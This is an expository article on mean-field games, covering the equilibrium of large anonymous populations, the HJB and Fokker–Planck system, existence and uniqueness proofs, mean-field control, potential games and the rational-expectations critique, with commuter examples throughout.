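# Mean-Field Games: Equilibrium, the Master Equation and the Limits of Learning from Fixed Data

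## Games with very many small players

Mean-field game theory studies very large populations of similar players, each too small to affect the population as a whole but affected by it. The theory replaces the game among all the players with the problem of one typical player, who chooses the best course of action given the distribution of the population. It then requires this distribution to be the one that results when every player chooses that way. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) lists applications in macroeconomics, finance, carbon emissions, crowd motion and epidemic management.

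The weekday morning commute is an example of such a game. Each commuter is a *player*. Her *state* is everything about her that affects what happens next, here her position and whether she has set out. Her *action* is what she does at a given moment, such as waiting five more minutes or turning onto the motorway. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action for every time and state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. The *cost* of a morning is the number of minutes on the road, plus a penalty for arriving late and perhaps a smaller one for arriving early. The *value function* gives the lowest expected cost she can achieve from a given time and state onwards. At 7.40 it is higher for someone still at home than for someone halfway to work.

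Each driver's best policy depends on what the other drivers do, because they fill the roads. Game theory handles this circularity with the idea of equilibrium, which goes back to Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can lower her cost by changing her policy while the others keep theirs.

Suppose a thousand commuters each choose once between two roads. The back road always takes 40 minutes. The motorway takes 20 minutes when empty and 20 + 40*p* minutes when a share *p* of the commuters use it. If half of them take the motorway, both roads take 40 minutes. This even split is a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who leaves the motorway gains nothing, and a driver who joins it raises the share to 0.501 and takes 40.04 minutes, which is 2.4 seconds longer than the back road.

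To minimise the average journey time, a planner would send only a quarter of the commuters along the motorway. Then 250 people would take 30 minutes and 750 would take 40, so the average would fall from 40 minutes at equilibrium to 37.5. But anyone on the back road could save almost ten minutes by switching, so this arrangement would not last if people chose their own routes. Delarue (2022), in *Mean-Field Games*, compares the two problems, and the planner's version for a large population is called mean-field control. A game can also have more than one equilibrium. Guo and Laurière give the example of two people who each earn a reward only if both choose the same fruit. Both choosing apples is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing bananas.

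### Time, noise and data

The two-road game ends after one move, but a real commute takes place over time. If time advances in steps and everyone else's behaviour stays fixed, the usual model of one player's problem is a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward at each step. A learner who does not know these probabilities and rewards can find a policy in three ways. The first is interaction, which means trying actions in the real system and observing the results. The second is to use a simulator, a program that produces the outcome of any action the learner wants to test. The third is to use fixed data, a record of past states, actions and rewards that the learner cannot add to.

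When the model is known, a backward calculation solves the problem. Write $r_t(s,a)$ for the reward of action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and $P_t(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability of moving to state $s'$. The best achievable value $V_t(s)$ then satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which Guo and Laurière solve from the last step to the first:

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big\{r_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big\}.$$

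The expression in braces, called the *Q-function*, is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. Many learning algorithms estimate it directly. A month of location records from commuters' phones would be fixed data in the sense above. They cover only that month's traffic, which is a problem if the policy under study would change the traffic.

Most of the founding theory lets time run continuously. Randomness then usually enters as *Brownian motion*, a continuous random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent, with a normal distribution of mean zero and a variance equal to the length of the interval. A *controlled stochastic differential equation* describes a state that moves, over each short interval, by a steady amount that the player can steer plus a small random shock. For player $i$, in a form close to Delarue's,

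$$dX^i_t=b(X^i_t,\mu^N_t,\alpha^i_t)\,dt+\sigma\,dW^i_t .$$

Here $X^i_t$ is the player's state at time $t$, $\alpha^i_t$ her action, $W^i$ her own Brownian motion and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise, while $\mu^N_t$ is the distribution of all $N$ players over the possible states. The function $b$, the *drift*, might be the speed at which she tries to drive, reduced by the traffic around her. Delarue also allows a second noise term that hits everybody at once, as a snowfall would. The player's expected cost is

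$$J_i=\mathbb E\Big[\int_0^T f(X^i_t,\mu^N_t,\alpha^i_t)\,dt+g(X^i_T,\mu^N_T)\Big],$$

where $f$ is the cost per unit of time on the way and $g$ is a final cost, such as the penalty for being late at time $T$. All players share the same $b$, $f$ and $g$.

Some papers have players minimise costs, and others have them maximise rewards. In the theory sections below, players minimise costs. In the learning sections they maximise rewards, as in most work on learning. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so results in one form also hold in the other once the inequalities are reversed.

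### The exact game with N players

In the exact game a player's value function depends on the states of all the players, because a queue forming ten kilometres ahead already bears on the delay she should expect. Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015), in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*, write the equilibrium as a system of $N$ equations, the *Nash system*. Without common noise, and with $\sigma=\sqrt2$ to keep the constants simple, the equation for player $i$ is

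$$-\partial_t v^i-\sum_{j=1}^N\Delta_{x_j}v^i+H(x_i,D_{x_i}v^i)+\sum_{j\neq i}D_pH(x_j,D_{x_j}v^j)\cdot D_{x_j}v^i=F^i(x_1,\dots,x_N),$$

with a given final cost $v^i(T,\cdot)=G^i$. The unknown $v^i(t,x_1,\dots,x_N)$ is player $i$'s value function, and $F^i$ is the part of her running cost that depends on where everyone is. The symbol $D_{x_j}$ stands for the gradient with respect to player $j$'s position and $D_p$ for the gradient of $H$ in its second argument. The terms with $\Delta_{x_j}$, sums of second derivatives, account for the noise in each player's movement.

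The *Hamiltonian* $H$ represents player $i$'s own optimisation. If moving at velocity $a$ costs $|a|^2/2$ per unit of time, then $H(x,p)=|p|^2/2$ and her best velocity is $-D_{x_i}v^i$, so she moves in the direction in which her remaining cost falls fastest. The last sum on the left represents the effect of the other players' movements on player $i$'s remaining cost. Each player $j$ moves according to $v^j$, which is also unknown. The equation for $v^i$ therefore contains the derivatives of all the other value functions and cannot be solved on its own.

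The size of the unknowns is as serious a problem as the coupling. If fifty commuters share a single road divided into a hundred positions, their joint state has $100^{50}=10^{100}$ possible values. A direct numerical method would need a number for each of them, at every time step, for each of fifty functions. Even a commuter who had the solution would need to track the other forty-nine to apply it. In *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) give this demand for information as a reason to look for simpler strategies, because exact Nash play in their model requires every player to know the states and dynamic parameters of all players.

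### What anonymity buys

A commuter does not care which people are in front of her, only how many there are and where. Lacker (2018), in *Mean field games and interacting particle systems*, describes games with this property as *anonymous*: exchanging the names of the players changes nothing. Everything that player $i$ needs to know about the others is then in their *empirical distribution*,

$$m^{N,i}=\frac1{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\delta_{x_j},$$

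where $\delta_{x_j}$ is a unit of weight placed at the position of player $j$. In plain terms it is the share of the other commuters at each place. If $F^i$ and $G^i$ depend only on a player's own state and this distribution, in the same way for every player, then so does her value function. Cardaliaguet and colleagues use this fact to write all $N$ unknown functions as a single one, $v^N(t,x_i,m^{N,i})$.

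Counting the players in each state, instead of tracking every player separately, greatly reduces the number of joint states, but not enough when there are many players. Twenty commuters spread over ten districts have $10^{20}$ joint states. Recording only one commuter's district and how many of the other nineteen are in each district leaves about 69 million, which a computer can handle. With a thousand commuters, the head counts alone can take about $3\times10^{21}$ values, which is too many for a computer to handle.

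From there on, it helps that each player has little influence on the distribution of actions. Lacker proves this for a game in which all players move once, simultaneously. He measures the change in the distribution by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is weight times distance moved. If one of $N$ players switches from action $a$ to action $b$ and the others don't change, only a weight of $1/N$ has to move. The distribution therefore shifts by at most $C/N$ if no two actions are further apart than $C$. It also makes little difference whether a player counts herself as part of the crowd. *A short course on Mean field games* (Cardaliaguet, 2021) bounds the gap between the distribution of all the players and that of the others by $2/N$.

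In the two-road example, each driver on the motorway adds 2.4 seconds to its travel time when there are a thousand commuters, but only 2.4 thousandths of a second when there are a million. The argument requires costs that vary continuously with the distribution, which Lacker assumes. If the city imposed a toll whenever more than half the commuters took the motorway, a single driver could trigger it for everybody, however large the population.

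A large population has a second benefit when players move at random. Their separate shocks tend to average out, so if no common noise disturbs the whole population, its distribution becomes nearly predictable. A commuter can then treat the traffic at each hour as given and work out her own best response, a problem that involves one player's state instead of $N$. Economists make the same assumption when they treat households as price takers. In the Aiyagari model of saving, which Guo and Laurière give as an example, each household takes the wage and the interest rate as fixed, although the households together determine both.

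### From a continuum of players to mean-field games

Game theorists studied populations of negligible players long before the dynamic theory. Cardaliaguet and colleagues credit Robert Aumann with the *non-atomic game*, in which the players form a continuum and each has zero weight. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, extended Nash's existence theorem to such games. He also showed that, under a restriction on the payoffs, they have an equilibrium in which no player randomises, which a game with finitely many players may lack.

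For a one-move game of this kind, let $F(x,m)$ be the cost of choice $x$ when the population's choices have distribution $m$. In Cardaliaguet's formulation, a distribution $\bar m$ is an equilibrium if it puts all its weight on choices that minimise $F(\cdot,\bar m)$. In the two-road example, only the even split is an equilibrium. If fewer than half the commuters took the motorway, it would be the faster road, so those on the other road would not be minimising their cost. The reverse holds if more than half took it.

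Most of this earlier work was static, as Huang and colleagues observed in 2006, although the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal published a study of anonymous sequential games in 1988. Two groups independently developed the theory in its present form at about the same time. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions worked in Paris and introduced the name around 2005. Their best-known account is *Mean field games* (Lasry and Lions, 2007). Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines came to the theory from control engineering and called their version the Nash certainty equivalence principle.

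The term "mean field" comes from statistical physics, where it refers to replacing the separate pulls of very many particles on one another with their average effect. In a toy model from Lacker's notes, each of $N$ particles drifts towards the average position of all the particles, at a rate proportional to its distance from that average, and each also receives independent Brownian shocks. The pulls cancel when summed, so the average moves only by the average of the shocks, whose variance is proportional to $1/N$. When $N$ is very large, the average therefore stays almost exactly where it started. Each particle behaves as if a fixed point were attracting it, and the particles become nearly independent of one another.

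Mean-field games are difficult mostly because commuters, unlike particles, choose how to move based on what they expect others to do. A particle's law of motion is part of the model and depends only on where the other particles are now. Lacker calls such systems "zero-intelligence" models. A commuter's law of motion is her policy, which is unknown, and a sensible policy depends on future traffic. Someone who leaves home at 7.10 does so because of the congestion she expects at 7.40, and that congestion will consist of people who made the same kind of forecast. The population's distribution evolves forward from where everyone starts the day, while each player's value function has to be computed backward from the time of arrival. In a mean-field equilibrium, the commuters' choices produce the traffic they forecast.

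## Mean-field equilibrium and the two equations that describe it

The *population flow* $\mu=(\mu_t)_{0\le t\le T}$ is the path that the population's distribution follows over time. Without common noise, a single player can take it as given. Carmona and Delarue (2012), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Mean-Field Games*, break the search for an equilibrium into three steps:

1. Guess a population flow $\mu$.
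2. Solve the problem of one *representative player* who faces this flow. She chooses her actions $\alpha_t$ to minimise $\mathbb E\big[\int_0^T f(X_t,\mu_t,\alpha_t)\,dt+g(X_T,\mu_T)\big]$, where her state moves according to $dX_t=b(X_t,\mu_t,\alpha_t)\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t$.
3. Work out the *law* of her state, meaning its probability distribution, at each time under her optimal policy. Require it to equal $\mu_t$.

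The matching condition in the last step is stated for one player but applies to the whole crowd. All players have the same costs and use the same policy, and their shocks are independent, so in a very large population the probability that a player is in a given place equals the share of players there.

Let $\Phi(\mu)$ be the flow that results when everyone responds optimally to the guess $\mu$. A *mean-field equilibrium* is a *fixed point* of $\Phi$, meaning a flow with $\Phi(\mu)=\mu$, together with the policy that is optimal against it. In the commuters' two-road game, the only fixed point is the even split. If the guess is that 30% take the motorway, everyone's best response is to take it, and if the guess is that everyone takes it, everyone prefers the back road. If each response became the next guess, the guesses would alternate between the two extremes forever, so the definition alone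 does not provide a way to compute an equilibrium.

The optimal policy depends only on the time and the player's own state, so a commuter who has it no longer needs to watch the other drivers. This removes the need for information that Huang and colleagues saw in exact Nash play. But to find the policy, she needs to know the entire flow in advance.

### Deriving the two equations

In the version of the theory that Lasry and Lions made standard, two partial differential equations express the fixed point. The simplest case lets each player choose her velocity $a_t$ directly:

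$$dX_t=a_t\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t .$$

Moving at velocity $a$ from position $x$ costs $L(x,a)$ per unit of time. The population has density $m(t)$ at time $t$ and adds a cost $F(x,m(t))$. The final cost is $G(x,m(T))$.

Hold the flow fixed and let $u(t,x)$ be the representative player's value function. Over a short interval of length $h$ she pays a little and then continues from wherever she has arrived:

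$$u(t,x)\approx\min_a\Big\{\big(L(x,a)+F(x,m(t))\big)h+\mathbb E\big[u(t+h,X_{t+h})\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the Bellman equation with a very small time step. Itô's formula, the chain rule for randomly moving states, approximates the expectation by

$$u+h\Big(\partial_tu+a\cdot Du+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta u\Big).$$

The second derivatives appear because a Brownian step over time $h$ has a typical size of $\sqrt h$, so its square is too large to neglect. Subtract $u$ from both sides, divide by $h$ and define the Hamiltonian by $H(x,p)=\max_a\{-a\cdot p-L(x,a)\}$. The result is the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation*:

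$$-\partial_tu-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta u+H(x,Du)=F(x,m),\qquad u(T,x)=G(x,m(T)).$$

The term $-\partial_tu$ is the rate at which the remaining cost falls over time for a player at a fixed place. $F$ is the crowding cost there. $H$ is the rate at which moving at the best velocity reduces her remaining cost, minus the cost of moving. The Laplacian term accounts for noise. At a local minimum of $u$, for example, noise raises her expected cost because any small random push takes her somewhere worse. The best velocity is $a^*=-D_pH(x,Du)$, which is $-Du$ for the quadratic cost $L=|a|^2/2$.

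Delarue shows how to check that a smooth solution of this equation is the lowest expected cost. For any policy, he adds the player's cost so far to the value $u(t,X_t)$ of what lies ahead. By Itô's formula, the expected total never falls over time, and it stays constant if she always uses $a^*$. At time $T$ the total is her whole cost. So no policy can have a lower expected cost than the initial value of $u$, and $a^*$ achieves that value.

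The second equation describes how the crowd moves when everyone uses velocity $a^*$. Take a smooth function $\varphi$ of position, such as one that is close to 1 on a stretch of motorway and 0 elsewhere. Its average over the population is then roughly the share of people on that stretch. Itô's formula gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int\varphi\,m\,dx=\int\Big(a^*\cdot D\varphi+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta\varphi\Big)m\,dx .$$

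Integration by parts moves the derivatives from $\varphi$ to $m$. Since the identity holds for every such $\varphi$, the density satisfies the *Fokker–Planck equation*:

$$\partial_tm-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta m-\operatorname{div}\big(m\,D_pH(x,Du)\big)=0,\qquad m(0)=m_0 .$$

The divergence term is the net flow of players into or out of each place due to deliberate movement. It has a minus sign because players move at velocity $-D_pH$. The Laplacian term describes how noise spreads players out, lowering peaks in the density and filling gaps. The total number of players does not change.

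The HJB equation depends on the crowd through $F$ and $G$, and the Fokker–Planck equation depends on the players' decisions through $Du$. A pair $(u,m)$ that solves both equations satisfies all three steps of the definition.

### Why one cannot simply step through time

Each equation is routine to solve when the solution to the other is known. Given the flow, a computer can start from $u(T)$ and work backward, and given $u$, it can start from $m_0$ and work forward. When both are unknown, neither calculation can start, because the first forward step requires $Du$ at time 0, which depends on the crowd at every later time, and the first backward step requires $G(x,m(T))$, which depends on the crowd's final distribution. Guessing $u(0)$ and running the HJB equation forward does not help. Noise smooths $u$ when the calculation runs backward from $T$, and running it forward reverses that smoothing,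 so small errors grow explosively.

Delarue compares the system to a pair of ordinary differential equations with conditions at opposite ends. In one of his examples

$$\dot x=-y,\quad \dot y=0,\qquad x(0)=x_0,\quad y(T)=g(x(T)).$$

When $g(x)=x$, these are the optimality conditions for someone who starts at $x_0$ and minimizes half the square of her speed, integrated over time, plus half the square of her final distance from zero. Since $y$ is constant, she ends at $x_0-Ty$, so the final condition becomes $y=x_0-Ty$, which gives $y=x_0/(1+T)$. This solution comes from an equation that links the two ends, and stepping from one end alone would not have produced it.

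The length of the horizon matters too. With $x_0=3$ and $T=\tfrac12$, the solution is $y=2$. Starting from the guess $y=0$ and substituting repeatedly into $3-y/2$ gives 3, 1.5, 2.25 and so on, converging to 2. With $T=2$, the solution is $y=1$, but substituting repeatedly into $3-2y$ from the same guess gives 3, −3, 9 and so on, growing in magnitude without bound. Similarly, if the coefficients of a mean-field game vary smoothly enough with the state and the distribution, an argument by repeated substitution proves that a short game has exactly one equilibrium, but longer games need a different argument.

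### Following one player instead of the whole crowd

A second description replaces the functions $u$ and $m$ with the random path of a single player. *An Introduction to Mean Field Games using probabilistic methods* (2019) traces the pair of partial differential equations to dynamic programming and this alternative to stochastic analysis. Let $Y_t=Du(t,X_t)$ be the player's marginal cost of position, the amount by which her remaining cost would rise if someone moved her slightly. For the quadratic cost $L=|a|^2/2$ the equations are

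$$dX_t=-Y_t\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t,\qquad dY_t=-D_xF\big(X_t,\mathcal L(X_t)\big)\,dt+Z_t\,dW_t,$$

with $X_0$ given and $Y_T=D_xG(X_T,\mathcal L(X_T))$, where $\mathcal L(X_t)$ is the law of $X_t$. Mathematicians call such a pair a *forward-backward stochastic differential equation*. The backward equation has two unknowns, $Y$ and $Z$, for a reason that Delarue explains with the case $F=0$. The final value $Y_T$ depends on shocks that have not yet happened, and the player at time $t$ cannot use them. The best she can do is to set $Y_t$ to the expected value of $Y_T$ given what has happened so far. The process $Z$ measures how much that expectation changes with each new shock.

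The system is of *McKean–Vlasov type*, meaning that the law of the solution appears in the equations. This imposes the matching condition. If $\mathcal L(X_t)$ were replaced by a guessed flow $\mu_t$, the system would describe one player's optimum against that guess. The equations come from the stochastic version of Pontryagin's maximum principle, which characterises an optimal path by following its marginal cost.

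Carmona and Delarue point out two advantages of this form. A single system covers both optimisation and the movement of the crowd, and the noise may be degenerate, meaning that some components of the state receive no random shocks. A typical example is a vehicle whose driver controls its acceleration. Noise may disturb the vehicle's speed, but its position changes only through the speed. The partial differential equations are harder to handle in such cases because they rely on noise in every direction to keep $u$ smooth.

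However, this approach requires convexity. Carmona and Delarue assume a drift that is linear in the player's state and action, and costs that are convex in both. Under these conditions, every solution of the system gives an optimal path. Carmona, Delarue and Lachapelle (2012) note in *Control of McKean-Vlasov Dynamics versus Mean Field Games* that without convexity, an optimal path must still satisfy the equations, but a solution may not be optimal. Delarue also presents a version in which $Y$ is the value function itself instead of its gradient. This version doesn't need costs that are convex in the state, but it requires noise in every direction and bounded coefficients.

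### Why an equilibrium exists

For games of any length, the usual proof that an equilibrium exists uses Schauder's fixed-point theorem. Let $E$ be a non-empty, closed and convex set in a normed space. If $\Phi$ is a continuous map from $E$ into itself and its values all lie in a compact set, then $\Phi$ has a fixed point. A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set.

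For a mean-field game, $\Phi$ maps a guessed flow to the flow of best responses. Delarue takes $E$ to be the set of continuous flows whose fourth moments, the averages of $|x|^4$, never exceed a constant $K$. This set is convex, because a mixture of two such flows is another. If the drift and the costs are bounded and the players start from a distribution with a finite fourth moment, the fourth moments of the best-response flows have a bound that holds for every guess, so $\Phi$ maps $E$ into itself when $K$ is large enough.

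Compactness has to hold at each time and along the whole path. At a fixed time, the bound on moments prevents any share of the population from escaping to infinity. Prokhorov's theorem, which Lacker reviews in his notes, then implies that any sequence of such distributions has a convergent subsequence. Along the path, the distributions at times $s$ and $t$ differ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{|t-s|}$ in Wasserstein distance, because players need time to move. The same bound holds for all the response flows, so the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem gives compactness for entire flows.

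The remaining condition is continuity, which means that a small change in the forecast traffic must produce only a small change in the resulting traffic. When noise acts in every direction, this follows from the stability of the HJB equation. Carmona and Delarue derive it from convexity instead. In their setting, a policy's cost exceeds the optimal cost by at least a fixed multiple of the mean squared difference between that policy and the optimal one. So if each policy costs nearly the same under two forecasts, the optimal policies for those forecasts must be close.

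Bounded costs exclude the quadratic ones that most examples use, so much of the paper's technical work goes into allowing unbounded costs. Carmona and Delarue approximate the costs by better-behaved ones and show that the solutions converge. This requires a condition they call *weak mean reversion*. Roughly, as the rest of the population moves further away, a player at the origin must not feel an ever stronger pull towards the population. Otherwise the players might follow one another out of any bounded region. The condition is stricter than necessary. It rules out a final cost of half the squared distance to the population's average position, and Carmona and Delarue acknowledge that weaker conditions suffice in linear-quadratic games.

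Schauder's theorem also assumes that each forecast has a single best response, and the two-road game violates this. The share of commuters who want the motorway jumps from 1 to 0 as the forecast passes one half, and at exactly one half every split is a best response. Kakutani's theorem covers such cases by allowing $\Phi$ to assign a set of responses to each forecast, provided that these sets are non-empty and convex and that limits of best responses are themselves best responses. In the two-road game, one half is among the best responses to a forecast of one half, so it is the equilibrium. Both theorems show that an equilibrium exists, but not how to find it or whether it is the only one.

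### Equilibrium and the planner's problem

*Mean-field control* is the problem of finding the common policy that gives the population the lowest average cost. A second routing example shows how this differs from equilibrium. One route always has a cost of 1, and the other has a cost of $p$, the share of people who use it. As long as $p<1$, the second route has the lower cost, so people switch to it until everyone uses it. In equilibrium everyone has a cost of 1, so the second route benefits no one.

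A planner would minimise the average cost

$$(1-p)\cdot1+p\cdot p .$$

The average cost is lowest at $p=\tfrac12$, where half the people have a cost of 1, the other half have a cost of 0.5, and the average is 0.75. The ratio of the equilibrium cost to the planner's cost is 4/3. *Numerical Methods for Mean Field Games* (Laurière, 2023) introduces this comparison by its usual name, the *price of anarchy*.

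An individual compares 1 with $p$, while the planner compares 1 with $2p$, because each additional driver spends time $p$ on the route herself and adds a total delay of $p$ for the drivers already on it. If the city charged a toll equal to $p$ on the second route, individuals would also compare 1 with $2p$, and their own choices would split them evenly between the routes.

In dynamic games the difference lies in the order of two operations, as Carmona and colleagues explain. For an equilibrium, the player first optimises against a fixed flow, and the matching comes afterwards. For mean-field control, the flow is the law of the controlled state from the outset, so it changes with every policy under consideration. The planner's objective is

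$$\mathbb E\Big[\int_0^Tf\big(X_t,\mathcal L(X_t),\alpha_t\big)\,dt+g\big(X_T,\mathcal L(X_T)\big)\Big],$$

which looks almost the same as the representative player's cost, with $\mathcal L(X_t)$ in place of $\mu_t$. A Nash test asks what happens if one player changes her policy while the others keep theirs. The planner's test asks what happens if they all change together.

The planner's version of the marginal cost $Y$ therefore contains an additional term. Suppose the crowd affects running costs only through the average of some quantity $\gamma(X_t)$, such as fuel use, while each player controls her velocity directly. Write $f(x,c,\alpha)$ for the running cost when this average is $c$. In equilibrium, the non-random part of the change in $Y$ is $-\partial_xf\,dt$. For the planner it is

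$$-\Big(\partial_xf+\mathbb E[\partial_cf]\,\gamma'(X_t)\Big)dt .$$

The new term is the effect of a player's position on the average, multiplied by the harm a higher average does to a typical player. In the routing example, the term is the second $p$.

*Forward-Backward Stochastic Differential Equations and Controlled McKean Vlasov Dynamics* (Carmona and Delarue, 2013) derives a maximum principle for the planner's problem that includes such terms in general. The resulting equations are again of McKean–Vlasov type. *Mean Field Forward-Backward Stochastic Differential Equations* (2012) also uses Schauder's theorem to prove that solutions exist for a class of equations that arises in both problems.

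### Potential games

In some games, called *potential games*, an equilibrium solves the first-order conditions of a single optimisation problem, even though nobody coordinates the players. In Laurière's one-move version, the cost of action $a$ when the population's actions have distribution $\nu$ is the derivative of some function $\mathcal F(\nu)$ with respect to the weight on $a$. Moving a small share of people from one action to another then changes $\mathcal F$ in proportion to the difference between the two costs. At a minimum of $\mathcal F$, no such move lowers $\mathcal F$, so every action in use has the lowest cost available, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

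For the routes that cost 1 and $p$, the potential is

$$\mathcal F(p)=(1-p)+\tfrac12p^2 .$$

The potential decreases until $p=1$, the equilibrium, while the average cost $(1-p)+p^2$ is lowest at $p=\tfrac12$. This example shows that the equilibrium can differ from the social optimum even with a convex potential, contrary to what Laurière's slides state. The two do coincide in special cases, for example when the cost of each route is proportional to the share of people on it, because the average cost is then exactly twice the potential.

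If $\mathcal F$ is convex, its minimisers are exactly the equilibria. Without convexity, the first-order conditions can also hold at points that are not minimisers. Suppose people choose between apples and bananas, and each fruit costs 1 minus the share of people who choose it, so everyone wants to be with the majority. The potential is minimised when everyone chooses the same fruit. An even split is also an equilibrium, because both fruits then cost the same, but it maximises the potential.

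The same idea works over time. Suppose $F(x,m)$ is the rate at which some function $\mathcal F(m)$ rises when a little more of the population is placed at $x$, and $G$ is related to a function $\mathcal G$ in the same way. Consider the problem of minimising

$$\int_0^T\Big(\int L(x,a)\,m\,dx+\mathcal F(m(t))\Big)dt+\mathcal G(m(T))$$

over all velocities $a$ and densities $m$ that satisfy the Fokker–Planck equation for $a$. The value function $u$ appears as the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint, and the first-order conditions are precisely the HJB and Fokker–Planck equations. An important case is a cost that depends only on the density at the player's own position, as in a crowded corridor. CIME's *Variational Mean Field Games* (2019), a summer-school course, starts from games of this kind and studies them with convex duality. The practical gain is that methods for minimising a function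 become available for finding an equilibrium. Many games have no potential, though, and for them the fixed-point problem remains.

### The foresight that equilibrium demands

The matching condition is also an assumption about what players know, because the representative player uses the true future flow to choose her policy. Economists call this assumption *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about the future agree with the probabilities the model generates. This is stronger than ordinary economic rationality, which requires only that people do the best they can given their beliefs. Without common noise, it means that players have perfect foresight about the crowd, although they still cannot predict their own shocks.

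Players in a mean-field game do not have to follow other individuals, and in that respect Lasry and Lions were right in 2007 to describe them as having only limited information about the game. But the equations still require players to know a great deal, as Moll and Ryzhik (2025) point out in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*. To forecast the flow correctly, each player must know the policy that others will use in every possible state and work out where it will take them all. Her response is optimal only if the others make the same forecast. Moll and Ryzhik write that all the mean-field games they know of in the mathematical literature implicitly make this assumption, known as rational expectations. Cardaliaguet (2012), in *Optimal Control and Mean Field Games (Part 1)*, had already listed economic equilibrium with rational expectations, which Guéant, Lasry and Lions studied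 in 2007, among the motivations for the theory.

The objection is strongest in macroeconomics. A household deciding how much to save cares about two numbers at each future date, the wage and the interest rate. In the model, these prices depend on the wealth and income of all households, so a household with rational expectations has to forecast the entire distribution of wealth and income to forecast two prices. Moll and Ryzhik consider it self-evident that real households and firms do not do this. They add that surveys of expectations regularly find that people disagree about the future, whereas in equilibrium everyone has the same correct forecast.

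One alternative builds on what economists have called *temporary equilibrium* since the 1930s. At each moment $t$, players observe the current distribution and project it forward with their own rule, which may be wrong. They solve the HJB equation backward against this projection and follow the resulting strategy for an instant. The actual distribution then evolves according to the Fokker–Planck equation, and the players make a new projection from it. If the rule does not itself depend on the players' value function, each projection needs only one forward calculation and one backward calculation, with no search for a fixed point. If the rule is correct, the scheme reduces to the usual pair of equations.

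In the commuting example, a driver might look at the roads at 7.10, assume that they will stay as they are and wait another quarter of an hour. If everyone does this, they all meet in a queue that none of them expected, and if the rule never changes, the same thing happens every morning. Moll and Ryzhik recognise that beliefs imposed by the modeller can be wrong repeatedly and do not adjust when a new toll or tax changes how everyone else behaves. They therefore let players revise their rule as they observe prices, so that their forecasts may become more accurate over time. Such learning makes rational expectations easier to defend for a journey that people repeat every weekday than for an evacuation, which most of them will experience only once.

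## When the equilibrium is unique

If a game has several equilibria, a player who knows the whole model still cannot forecast the population flow, because she also has to know which equilibrium the others expect. The existence theorems do not help with this. Uniqueness needs a further condition on the costs, and the most widely used one comes from Lasry and Lions. A cost $F$ satisfies *Lasry–Lions monotonicity* if, for every pair of distributions $m$ and $m'$,

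$$\int \big(F(x,m)-F(x,m')\big)\,d(m-m')(x)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The difference $m-m'$ is positive where $m$ has more people than $m'$ and negative where it has fewer. When people move, costs must not fall, on average, in the places that gain people relative to those that lose them. Roughly, crowding must not make a place more attractive.

The congestion cost $F(x,m)=c\,m(x)$, with $c>0$, is proportional to the density at the player's own position. It passes the test because the integral is $c\int(m-m')^2dx$. The two-road game also passes. If the share on the motorway changes from $q$ to $p$, the motorway's travel time changes by $40(p-q)$ minutes and the back road's stays the same, so the integral is $40(p-q)^2$.

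For a game with one move, the proof of uniqueness is short. Suppose $m$ and $m'$ are both equilibria. In $m$, every player chooses an action that minimizes the cost $F(\cdot,m)$, so the average of $F(\cdot,m)$ over $m$ is no higher than over $m'$. The same holds with $m$ and $m'$ exchanged. Adding the two inequalities shows that the integral above is at most zero. If it is strictly positive whenever the distributions differ, as in the two-road game, then $m$ and $m'$ must be the same.

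### The proof for games over time

The dynamic proof compares two solutions $(u_1,m_1)$ and $(u_2,m_2)$ of the HJB and Fokker–Planck equations that start from the same population. It follows a single number over time:

$$D(t)=\int(u_1-u_2)(m_1-m_2)\,dx .$$

Differentiate $D$ and substitute the HJB equation for $\partial_tu$ and the Fokker–Planck equation for $\partial_tm$. The noise terms have opposite signs in the two equations, so they cancel after integration by parts. The other terms are easiest to read with the notation

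$$B(q,p)=H(x,q)-H(x,p)-D_pH(x,p)\cdot(q-p),$$

which is the height of $H$ at $q$ above its tangent at $p$. Collecting the terms that contain $m_1$ and those that contain $m_2$ gives

$$D'(t)=-\int\big(F(x,m_1)-F(x,m_2)\big)(m_1-m_2)\,dx-\int m_1B(Du_2,Du_1)\,dx-\int m_2B(Du_1,Du_2)\,dx .$$

The first integral is non-negative because $F$ is monotone. The other two are non-negative because $H$ is convex and a convex function never lies below its tangents. So $D$ never rises. It starts at zero, because both solutions have the same initial population. At time $T$ it equals $\int(G(x,m_1)-G(x,m_2))(m_1-m_2)\,dx$, which is non-negative if the final cost is monotone too. Since $D$ never rises, it must then be zero throughout, so every integral in $D'(t)$ vanishes.

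If $H$ is strictly convex, as $|p|^2/2$ is, then $B$ vanishes only when $Du_1=Du_2$. Both populations therefore start from the same distribution and move with the same velocity, so $m_1=m_2$. The two HJB equations are then identical, so $u_1=u_2$. If $F$ is strictly monotone, the first integral gives $m_1=m_2$ directly, and $H$ only needs to be convex.

The proof also relies on the Hamiltonian being *separable*, meaning that the crowd enters the HJB equation only through $F$, separately from the player's choice of velocity. If moving through a crowd is harder than moving through an empty street, $H$ depends on $m$ as well, and the derivative of $D$ contains terms that the condition on $F$ does not control.

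The integration by parts also needs $u$ and $m$ to be smooth enough. Graber and Mészáros (2022) explain in *On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* that noise in every direction typically ensures this, and that without such noise, Lasry–Lions monotonicity may determine the value function but not the population flow.

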